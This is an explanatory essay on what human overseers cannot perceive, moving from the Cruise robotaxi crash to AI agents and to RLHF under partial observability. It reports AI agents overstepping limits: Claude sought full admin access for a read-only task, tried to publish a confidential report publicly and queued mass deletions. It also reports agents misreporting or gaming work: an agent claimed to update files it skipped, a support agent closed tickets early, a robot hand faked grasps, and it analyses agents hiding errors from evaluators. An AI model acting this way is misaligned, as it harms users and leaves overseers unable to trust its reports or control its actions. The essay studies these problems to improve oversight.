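A person supervising several drones can't look at every display at once, but can hear an alert while looking elsewhere. Donmez, Cummings and Graham (2009), in *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, compared two kinds of sound in a simulation with military participants. One was the conventional alert, a single beep when a drone had strayed a set distance from its course or was running late. The other was a continuous sound that changed with the state of the task, which could let operators hear a drone drifting before it strayed far enough to trigger a beep.

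The continuous sounds improved monitoring whether participants supervised one drone or several, but they could drown out other alerts and interfere with tasks that required divided attention. An operator who missed a beep for that reason had to rely on the screen again, which the designers had added sound to avoid. Like the force alarms in surgery, both kinds of alert cover only what their designers chose to measure, in this case course and timing.

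### How the Cruise software misclassified a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 6 metres with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

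Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Both reports, which Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024), are unusually detailed, but the company paid for them. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

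Exponent found no faulty sensor or computer. The software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact instead of a frontal one. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, a laser scanner that tracks nearby objects, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of an error in its map, the software rejected that position.

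The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again at 1.83 seconds. Over the next seven seconds, several sensors recorded evidence of the woman underneath. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected but didn't classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the system that prevents wheelspin activated because her body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch between the wheel speeds made the car begin to stop, and it came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without that mismatch, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

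A mechanical measurement made the car stop dragging the woman, whom the software had failed to recognise from camera and lidar data. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car's ability to drive, not as evidence of a person. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. A driver would probably have felt the wheel go over something, even without seeing the road under the car.

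### What Cruise's staff saw and heard

Nobody was supervising that car continuously. Cruise's remote assistants worked in a control room in Arizona. *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024) reports that each assistant monitored the fleet on three screens and suggested routes to cars that got stuck. Koopman (2024) calculates in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the assistants connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. An assistant who connected at five seconds and needed two more to understand the picture and press a stop control would have acted after the car had begun to stop by itself.

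How much the assistants understood is unclear. A Cruise employee interviewed them more than a week later. According to the notes, one saw the woman land on the car's hood and said "you could see and hear the bumps", and the other saw the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that the assistants seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't establish this, because a person can hear bumps without realising that someone is under the wheels. One assistant declined Quinn Emanuel's interview request and the other didn't respond. The assistants had reported the event as a minor collision, which suggests they hadn't understood it or hadn't passed on what they knew.

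Managers elsewhere had to rely on recordings, which became available over about nine hours.

| When staff had it | Recording | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | 3 seconds, low resolution, with sound | The car's collision with the woman | Most or all of the dragging |
| 9:32 p.m. | 14 seconds, silent | The other driver hitting her and throwing her into the car's path | The dragging |
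| 10:04 p.m. | 21 seconds, a slowed version for the media | The first collision | The car's own impact and the dragging |
| Ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff notified at 6:28 a.m. | 45 seconds, nine camera views, silent | The whole event, with the dragging in one view | Sound |

The 14-second clip was accurate but ended before the Cruise car moved again. It showed that another driver had hit the woman first, which the early news reports had left out, so managers spent the night trying to correct the story. They wrote in their notes for reporters that the Cruise car had stopped immediately after the impact, and nothing in the clip contradicted this. The longer recordings also had no sound, so managers couldn't hear the bumps that one assistant had described.

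Better evidence existed, but it reached managers slowly. A contractor at the scene noticed blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and took more than 100 photos and videos. As instructed, he brought his phone to Cruise's offices instead of uploading the files to the usual channel, and they were in the company database by 2:23 a.m. The full video was ready at about the same time, but the system didn't notify anyone until all the car's other data had uploaded. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out what had happened from data the remote assistance centre had held for about six hours. The data showed the car stopping beside the other vehicle and then moving forward one or two car lengths.

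### Missing signals and undisclosed facts

The remote assistants couldn't have prevented the car from moving, however closely they watched, because it moved a twentieth of a second after stopping. The setup gave them no signal they could have used for that decision. The managers' ignorance overnight was easier to prevent, because someone could have asked the assistants what they had heard or set the system to send an alert as soon as the full video was ready.

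By the end of a 6 a.m. meeting, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging. Employees still told reporters that the car had stopped immediately. In meetings with regulators, they planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had asked in advance whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that the woman was trapped. But during its meeting with Cruise, a poor internet connection froze or blanked the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

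San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the same video without interruptions, and they did ask about the dragging, which suggests the bad connection mattered. The regulators on that connection were also remote overseers, since they depended on video sent by someone else. However, they would have known about the dragging if a Cruise employee had simply told them.

Cruise's spoken accounts could also mislead. CPUC (2023) filed a statement by an employee whom Cruise had called the day after the crash. The caller said that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, but didn't mention that it then travelled 6 metres. This omission made remote assistance sound like a safeguard that had worked.

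Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when California's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't notice the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In November, Cruise filed a recall affecting 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, the collision software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. More honest reporting would have informed regulators sooner, but only a change to the car could have prevented the dragging.

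### What a remote assistant needs to receive

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision before it moves. A pause would give the assistant time to use the video and sound, but a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that robotaxis blocking first responders prompted new Texas rules requiring licences, emergency response plans and stronger fleet oversight. If companies respond by making cars clear the road faster, they could repeat Cruise's mistake unless the cars can also detect a person underneath.

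No US rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to specify what a remote assistant must be able to see or hear. Some officials would prefer to have a person in the car. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the city's proposal is partly about safety but even more about protecting drivers' jobs. A person behind the wheel would also feel the impacts and motion that a remote assistant can't. Federal regulators, however, are clearing the way for cars without steering wheels and eventually without brake pedals, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (ABC News, 2026). Someone riding in such a car could still feel a bump, but would need another way to stop the car.

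Remote assistants may also need better information about passengers. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home and woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. On video, a sleeping passenger can look much like an unconscious one. A driver could shake the passenger's shoulder, but a remote assistant can only speak, and only if the car has a working audio link.

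A surgeon at a console sees continuous video whether or not the robot's software has detected a problem. A remote assistant may see a car only when its software opens a link or sends a clip, and then receives only the signals that the software or its designers have selected. If the Cruise software had missed the collision altogether, it might not have alerted anyone.

Suppose software recognises 90% of dangerous events and a person notices 90% of those they can see. If the person watches continuously and their mistakes are independent of the software's, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of events. If the person sees only the events that the software recognises, they never see the other 10%, which is ten times as many. But continuous watching would require many supervisors, because one person can't follow hundreds of cars, and few people could stay that attentive through a long shift in which almost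 nothing goes wrong.

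## What overseers of AI agents cannot perceive

Cruise's managers misjudged a collision partly because the clip they watched ended too early. Six years before that collision, a camera angle misled people who were judging a robot hand. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had introduced a way to train AI systems without writing down what counts as success. As OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. Software works out the scoring rule that best explains the person's choices, and the system then practises to raise its score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

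Another robot had to grasp an object. It learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on the video. The people choosing between clips lacked two signals, depth and contact. In the image from a single camera, how wide something looks depends on its distance:

apparent width ∝ actual width ÷ distance

In a hypothetical example, a ball 8 cm wide and 100 cm from the camera looks exactly as wide as a 6.4 cm gap between the robot's fingers 80 cm away, because 8 ÷ 100 = 6.4 ÷ 80. The ball would seem to fit between the fingers while the hand was still 20 cm short of it.

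The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that evaluators could estimate depth. Like a force display in surgery, the lines replaced a missing signal with a visible one. Evaluators still had to infer contact from the hand's position. A hand at the right depth can close around an object without holding it firmly, and only a touch sensor would measure the grip directly. Training made the gap in the evaluators' view more serious because it reinforced whatever they approved of, including a pose that hid a failure.

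### What a person approving an agent's actions receives

The overseer of an agent that works on software or websites sees text and screenshots instead of a hand. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends giving the overseer several controls, including a preview of the plan, a request to confirm risky steps, and a way to pause the agent or take over. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a system that has all of these controls and whose agent uses a web browser. It displays the plan, a description of each action, summaries, a live view of the browser and regular screenshots.

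Other overseers see less before an action happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or modifying files (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans so that an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who keep that setting no longer approve most actions one by one.

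People also ignore much of what they could see. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 and found that the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the finished code, and often treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners a year later and surveyed another 115. These practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure what the agents did with data or out of view.

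Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch an agent's errors. One reason is that AI systems make mistakes at rates and in patterns that such review doesn't detect. Another is that the actions an agent takes to produce an output can do harm even if the output is fine. For example, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the attempt. Without the check, a user testing the result would have found that billing access worked, and might not have noticed that the new role could also delete everything.

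Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running. They say this is hard because the agent produces reasoning, tool requests, plans and messages between its components faster than a person can read them, and because repeated requests for approval wear people down. Their paper draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, and it is mostly about the limits of human attention and skill. But they also write that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop", which means the person needs information as well as attention and skill.

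Regulation doesn't yet settle what information overseers must receive. Mitchell and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs and intervene, but that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this. The EU has since delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that many agents may not count as high-risk.

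### Five kinds of missing signal

An approver may miss a signal because nobody recorded it, because the software recorded it but doesn't display it, or because it is somewhere in a display too long to read. A channel is missing only in the first two cases, while in the third the approver lacks time or attention. The table applies this distinction to five kinds of information that an approver may need.

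| Information | Is it recorded? | Does the approver see it? |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system after an action | Usually, or someone can check it | Often only through the agent's own report |
| Effects outside the recorded session | Not in the transcript, but sometimes in another system's logs | No |
| Computation behind the stated reasoning | Not in a form people can read as reasons | No, only the agent's explanation |
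| What the agent looked at and omitted | What it opened, but not what it skipped | Partly, in a long trace |
| Effects on people who aren't present | Rarely, unless someone complains | No |

**The state of the system.** In a test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant believed the log, and a real customer would have received an incomplete order. Magentic-UI also displays the browser, so the participant had a way to see the cart.

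In other cases the approver has only the agent's report to rely on. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. The report didn't show the omission, but the user could have opened each file on their computer, much as the staff in the anaesthesia case could have fetched a monitor. A tool result in the transcript may not show such an omission either, because it often confirms only that a command ran without an error.

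**Effects outside the session.** When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked that too. If the upload had gone through, a stranger could have copied confidential work. The transcript would have recorded the upload but not who downloaded the file. The site might have logged the downloads, but the person approving Claude's actions wouldn't have had those logs.

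The approver may also lack information about the outside world before the agent acts. Anthropic notes that a command to send code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is public. A person who sees only the command can't tell which, however carefully they read it. In one incident, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of processors. The owners of those jobs would probably have discovered the damage before the person running the session did.

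Overseers cannot see the computation behind an agent's reasoning. Agents often explain their actions, but the explanation is more generated text and may not match what caused the action. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and was just as confident then as usual. That estimate can include only the wrong explanations the developer caught.

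Suppose a web page contains hidden text that tells an agent to enter the user's password on a fake login page. The agent does so and explains that it is signing in to download an invoice. The explanation seems sensible to the approver, but the password goes to a thief. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, with approvals turned off, attacks through hidden instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. The tests didn't measure how often the agent's explanation would have misled an approver.

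A company that runs a model could store the computations that produced each action, but a person approving the action couldn't read the agent's reasons from them. This matters most when an action, such as entering a password, is acceptable for one reason and harmful for another. If an agent only renames a scratch file, the approver can judge the action without knowing the reason for it.

**What the agent looked at and omitted.** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked participants to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. The estimate was evidently visible to a careful reader, so the other three weren't paying enough attention.

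The record had a real gap in a different task, which was to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. In most of the incorrect attempts, the agent never scrolled through the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. An action log records only what the agent opened, so reading all of it wouldn't reveal which recipes were missing. The approver would have to search the site themselves. A participant in a later study said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

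Overseers may not see how an agent affects people who aren't present. In one of the Reddit accounts, a company measured a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A customer might then wait for help that wasn't coming while the company's figures improved. The company could learn about this if the customer complained, but a customer who gave up would leave no record. In another account, an agent disclosed the names and reservation times of a restaurant's customers, who couldn't see the conversation and may never have known.

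### What people supervising agents fail to notice

To measure how often supervisors miss errors, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

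One program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this. A participant who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have seen a balance of 50 instead of zero. The researchers traced what people did in each attempt, and their counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

| What happened | Failures |
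|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 failures, then, participants never ran a test whose output would have revealed the defect. But the code was short and fully visible, so a sufficiently skilled reader could have found the defect without running anything. Participants didn't know what to look for, even though they had every channel they needed and not too much to read. Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%.

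The participants could at least probe the code, as a surgeon can pull gently on a doubtful stitch. Someone reviewing an agent's actions on a live system may not be able to do this, because an email or a deletion can't always be undone, whereas a test of a billing function can be run repeatedly.

Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

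In a much larger experiment reported by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The command was on the screen, in a short message that required an answer, so this was a failure of attention. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some might have been more careful with their own files at risk. But ordinary users also approve 97% of these prompts, although most of the commands are probably safe. The same users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

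Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of agent failures and asked how serious and how noticeable each would be. Across 23 types of failure, users tended to rate the more serious ones as less noticeable, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). These ratings are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show that people miss serious failures more often. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of private information said they had experienced it. Such leaks may be rare, or some of the others may have had one without noticing.

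### Are signals or attention scarcer?

The experiments with hidden defects and dangerous commands support the view that missing signals are a minor problem for AI agents. Digital work is unusually easy to record. A computer can save every command an agent runs and every version of a file it changes, whereas the force of a surgeon's pull is lost unless a sensor measures it. If the record is nearly complete, the limit on oversight is the time and attention of the people who read it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes this view, arguing that a single supervisor can't review every decision made by a fleet of agents and so must choose which agents and actions to scrutinise. It recommends that agents summarise their work and pass certain decisions to a person.

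With unlimited time, a perfectly attentive reader could identify the harm from the record in the cases of the dangerous commands, the ignored refunds and the incomplete pizza order, but not in the cases of the abandoned support customer, the skipped recipes and the copied report. The agent's record can describe exactly what the agent did but contain little about the results.

The experiments can't show how common each situation is. To count the errors that people miss, researchers have to know where the errors are and give participants a fair chance of finding them, so they tend to plant errors in code or commands that participants can see. Such experiments measure attention and skill, and their results would be the same whether unrecorded harms were rare or common. User reports include harms that the experiments leave out, but only those that somebody discovered.

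Evidence from better displays suggests that inattention only partly explains why overseers miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned interface that organised the agent's log by task requirement and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Their 12 participants judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful in such a small study. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. The researchers had based the display on the agent's own account, so it couldn't correct errors in the log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display marked it as complete too.

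Anthropic's automated check offers another comparison because it isn't subject to fatigue. In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past the check, Anthropic revised it, mainly by adding context such as whether a repository was public. On a separate set of attacks, the revised version caught about half of those the original had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Other changes may have helped, but the result suggests that the original missed some attacks because it lacked information.

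Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and fuller explanations would solve the problem, but they argue that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. They also draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators with less practice at the skills they need when it fails. If that applies to AI agents, people who supervise them for long periods may become worse at recognising even errors that appear in the record.

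The two shortages multiply. Roughly,

chance of catching a harm = share of harms that the record reveals × chance that the reviewer recognises them

Suppose the record reveals 70% of harms (an invented figure) and reviewers recognise 13.6% of those, as the paid testers did. They would catch about 9.5% of all harms. A complete record would raise that only to 13.6%, while perfect attention would raise it to 70%, so attention is the bigger problem. If the automated check, which recognised 89%, replaced the reviewers, it would catch about 62%. A complete record would then add 27 percentage points, compared with 8 for perfect attention.

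## How feedback from a partial view can reward hidden errors

When an overseer misses an agent's error, the harm may end with that task. But if the overseer's judgments are also used to train the agent, training can reinforce the error. For example, a robot hand learned to hover in front of an object because evaluators mistook this for a grasp.

The robot hand's training method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become common among AI developers. The evaluator may be a paid rater or an ordinary user. To infer the value of each run from the evaluator's choices, the software usually assumes that

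chance of picking run 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of run 1 − value of run 2)))

where β is larger for evaluators who pick the better run more reliably. If evaluators see everything that happened, enough choices reveal the value of every run, apart from a constant added to all of them, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best.

### How a partial view changes the score

*Partial observability* is the condition of a judge who sees only part of what happened and must infer the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out its effect on RLHF with a simple model:

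1. The agent acts, and a sequence of events s follows. It has a true value, G(s).
2. The evaluator sees an observation, O(s), such as a log. Different events can produce the same log.
3. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they give to each possible sequence s′.
4. The evaluator judges the run by its expected value under that belief.

The resulting score is

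G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum covers every sequence that might have happened. With enough comparisons, RLHF favours the agent with the highest average G_obs, even if another agent has a higher average G.

In their model, Lang and colleagues generously assume that evaluators apply their beliefs and values consistently. They also assume that evaluators don't know how the agent tends to behave. If evaluators knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, their mistakes about individual runs would cancel out and the average score would be correct, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

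An evaluator can misjudge a run in either direction:

overestimate = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimate = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to the truly best agent. An agent shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it more on average and it gets a higher score. It makes its results look better than they are. An agent shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less but its true performance is worse. It impresses evaluators with effort that should have gone into the task. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan, but instead spends the whole hour on the details, which leaves the advisor better informed but the student without a plan.

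Whenever RLHF favours an agent that isn't truly the best, and the best agent doesn't tie with it for the top score, the favoured agent must show at least one of these failures. The reason is short. On average,

score − true value = overestimate − underestimate

The favoured agent has a higher score than the best agent but a lower true value, so its score minus its true value is larger. That difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the favoured agent must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both.

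An agent can learn to hide errors without intending to deceive anyone. If it tries many ways of working and keeps those that score well, it may keep some that score well because they hide failures. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can learn to keep error messages out of the log if the evaluator takes their absence as a good sign, or to fill the log with unwanted detail if the evaluator is too suspicious of a log with little output.

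### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent can follow one of two plans, and a run is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Plan A succeeds 70% of the time and the evaluator can see its failures, so its average score is 0.7. Plan B succeeds only 60% of the time, but the evaluator can't see its failures, so every run looks the same. If the evaluator thinks each of these runs is 90% likely to have worked, each scores 0.9. Training would therefore favour plan B, although it fails more often.

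This is deceptive inflation. The evaluator scores each failed run of plan B 0.9 too high and each successful run 0.1 too low. Since 40% of runs fail and 60% succeed, these errors raise the average score by 0.36 and lower it by 0.06. The net increase of 0.30 is the gap between plan B's score and its true value. The evaluator scores plan A's runs correctly. They would prefer a visible success under plan A, worth 1, to any run of plan B, but plan A's visible failures lower its average.

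Now suppose the developers add a check that catches a share d of plan B's failures. Those runs score 0, and the rest still score 0.9 if the evaluator's belief about silent runs stays the same. The average becomes

score of plan B = 0.9 × (1 − 0.4d)

A check that catches half of the hidden failures lowers plan B's score only to 0.72, so training still rewards the agent more for hiding failures. The score falls below 0.7 only when d, the share of hidden failures caught, is more than about 56%.

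The required share depends heavily on how much the evaluator trusts silence:

| Evaluator's belief that a silent run worked | Share of hidden failures the check must catch |
|---|---|
| 70% | None (the plans tie without a check) |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 100% | 75% |

Adding a check may change that belief. Evaluators who know that a check has run may trust a silent result more, just as a surgeon may take a quiet force alarm to mean that everything is safe. If their belief rises from 90% to 95%, a check that catches 60% of failures is no longer good enough.

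Evaluators also can't raise d by studying the same log more closely if the failures leave no mark in it. The check has to measure something the log doesn't record, as a force sensor does for a surgeon who can't see how hard they are pulling. Even then, d may fall during training, because a version of plan B whose failures happen to escape the check would score higher than the original.

Distrusting silent runs in general can also lead an evaluator to favor the worse plan. Suppose plan C runs silently and succeeds 80% of the time, but the evaluator thinks a silent run has only a 50% chance of having worked. Plan C scores 0.5 and loses to plan A, although plan C succeeds more often. Choosing plan A for its visible results would then be overjustification.

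### Modelling what the evaluator believed

The software can reward hidden errors partly because it treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of what really happened. It could instead treat them as judgments of what the evaluator *believed* had happened. If the developers know that an evaluator approved a run because it seemed to have succeeded, they can reward success and not the silent failure.

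Lang and colleagues proved how far this can go if the developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. A set of values G̃ fits all the evaluator's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ ∈ ker B ∩ im Γ

Here G is the true set of values and c is the harmless constant. B is a table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each observation, and ker B is the set of all changes in value that average to zero under those beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. Γ adds up the rewards for individual situations to give the value of a whole run, so im Γ contains every set of values that such rewards can produce. Feedback cannot determine any change that could be part of what the evaluator wants but would never alter their choices. If the only such change is zero, the feedback determines the true values up to the constant.

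In Plan B, the evaluator believes a silent run has a 90% chance of success and values success at 1 and failure at 0, so the run scores 0.9. The score would be the same if a silent success were worth 0.8 and a silent failure 1.8, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9. Even software with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs couldn't determine which values are correct from judgments of silent runs alone. An agent trained on the second set of values would try to fail silently.

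Other runs can sometimes settle the question. If a silent success leads to exactly the same situation as a visible one, both must be worth the same, and choices between visible runs show that success is worth 1. A silent failure must then be worth 0. The theorem accounts for this through im Γ, which excludes values that treat identical situations differently.

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training in four toy cases, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, while the belief-aware version found it in three. In two of the cases, a successful installation left no message in the log. When the evaluator was 90% confident that a missing message meant success, ordinary training led the agent to skip the installation. When the evaluator was 10% confident, it led the agent to write an overlong log. Belief-aware training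 led the agent to install the program quietly both times.

In the other two cases, the agent could hide error messages, and the theorem implied that feedback did not determine all of the values. Belief-aware training still produced an agent that hid errors in one case, but found the best behaviour in the other, which the researchers attributed to luck. They also proved that, where feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

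Real evaluators don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the agent finished the task or deleted a file. In the simplest case,

evaluator's score = sum of (feature as the evaluator believes it to be × value of the feature)

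true value = sum of (feature as it really is × value of the feature)

Suppose an evaluator scores a run 1 when they believe it finished the task, and −2 when they believe it also deleted an important file. The software can infer that finishing is worth 1 and the deletion −3. If a later run deletes such a file out of the evaluator's sight and receives a 1, the software can correct the score to −2.

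The evaluator must notice some of the deletions for this to work, though not all of them. If they never believe a file has gone missing, their scores contain no information about how bad that is. Lang and Forré conclude that any bad feature that can occur must sometimes be apparent to the evaluator. Prior knowledge can fill some of the gaps. In one of their examples, a simulated hand presses a button while the evaluator watches from below and can't tell certain positions apart. The feedback determines the true values if the software can assume that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, but not otherwise.

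The correction also needs a record of what the agent did. Software can correct for a deletion recorded in a log that the evaluator never opened, but not for harm that no system recorded. Belief modelling can therefore make up for information the evaluator lacks only when the software has it.

Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to represent the features of the full record and a second version of the model to represent what the evaluator believed. The developers could show the second version only what the evaluator saw, ask it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might miss the same things. The researchers call matching the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments with it.

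An evaluator's beliefs may also change too easily to be modelled once and reused. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) report a study with human participants in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and priming could change those beliefs. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An evaluator who assumes the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and an imperfect car trained on that preference may go over the edge.

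Those beliefs are about what an agent can do, while the belief about a silent run is about what the agent has already done. But if priming can also change how much evaluators trust a silent run, a remark in their instructions could matter as much as a better check. In the worked example, lowering their confidence from 90% to 80% reduces the share the check must catch from 56% to 31%. The finding is a problem for anyone who assumes evaluators' beliefs are fixed, but it also suggests that developers could make those beliefs more accurate by telling evaluators how often the agent fails.

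Li, Liu and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) that existing methods require someone to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, which isn't feasible for agents that work in open-ended language. This is a strong objection to the 2024 method. The 2025 proposal might avoid it by having a model represent the beliefs, but only if that model makes the same mistakes as the evaluator.

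### An agent that knows more than its overseer

If the agent knows about a problem that its overseer can't see, it could tell them. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses when this would work. In one of its examples, a non-technical executive supervises a coding agent that proposes to rewrite part of a company's login software. The agent has read the code and found a bug that the change would expose, causing login failures at busy times. The executive can't assess the code but knows, as the agent doesn't, how much reliability matters compared with performance.

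The agent can go ahead or ask. If it asks, the executive can approve the change or stop it, but if it goes ahead, the executive has no chance to intervene. In arbitrary units, the change is worth +430 if the code is sound and −840 if it has the bug. Asking costs 100. Before hearing from the agent, the executive thinks there is a 30% chance of a bug, so the expected value of the change is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

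The executive would approve the change based on that estimate. They would stop it only if they thought the chance of a bug was above 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34%.

Now suppose the executive treats the agent's question as routine and learns nothing from it. They would approve the change anyway, so asking would cost 100 and prevent nothing. The agent therefore makes a change it knows is harmful, causing a loss of 840. The executive has the authority to stop the change but doesn't know it is harmful.

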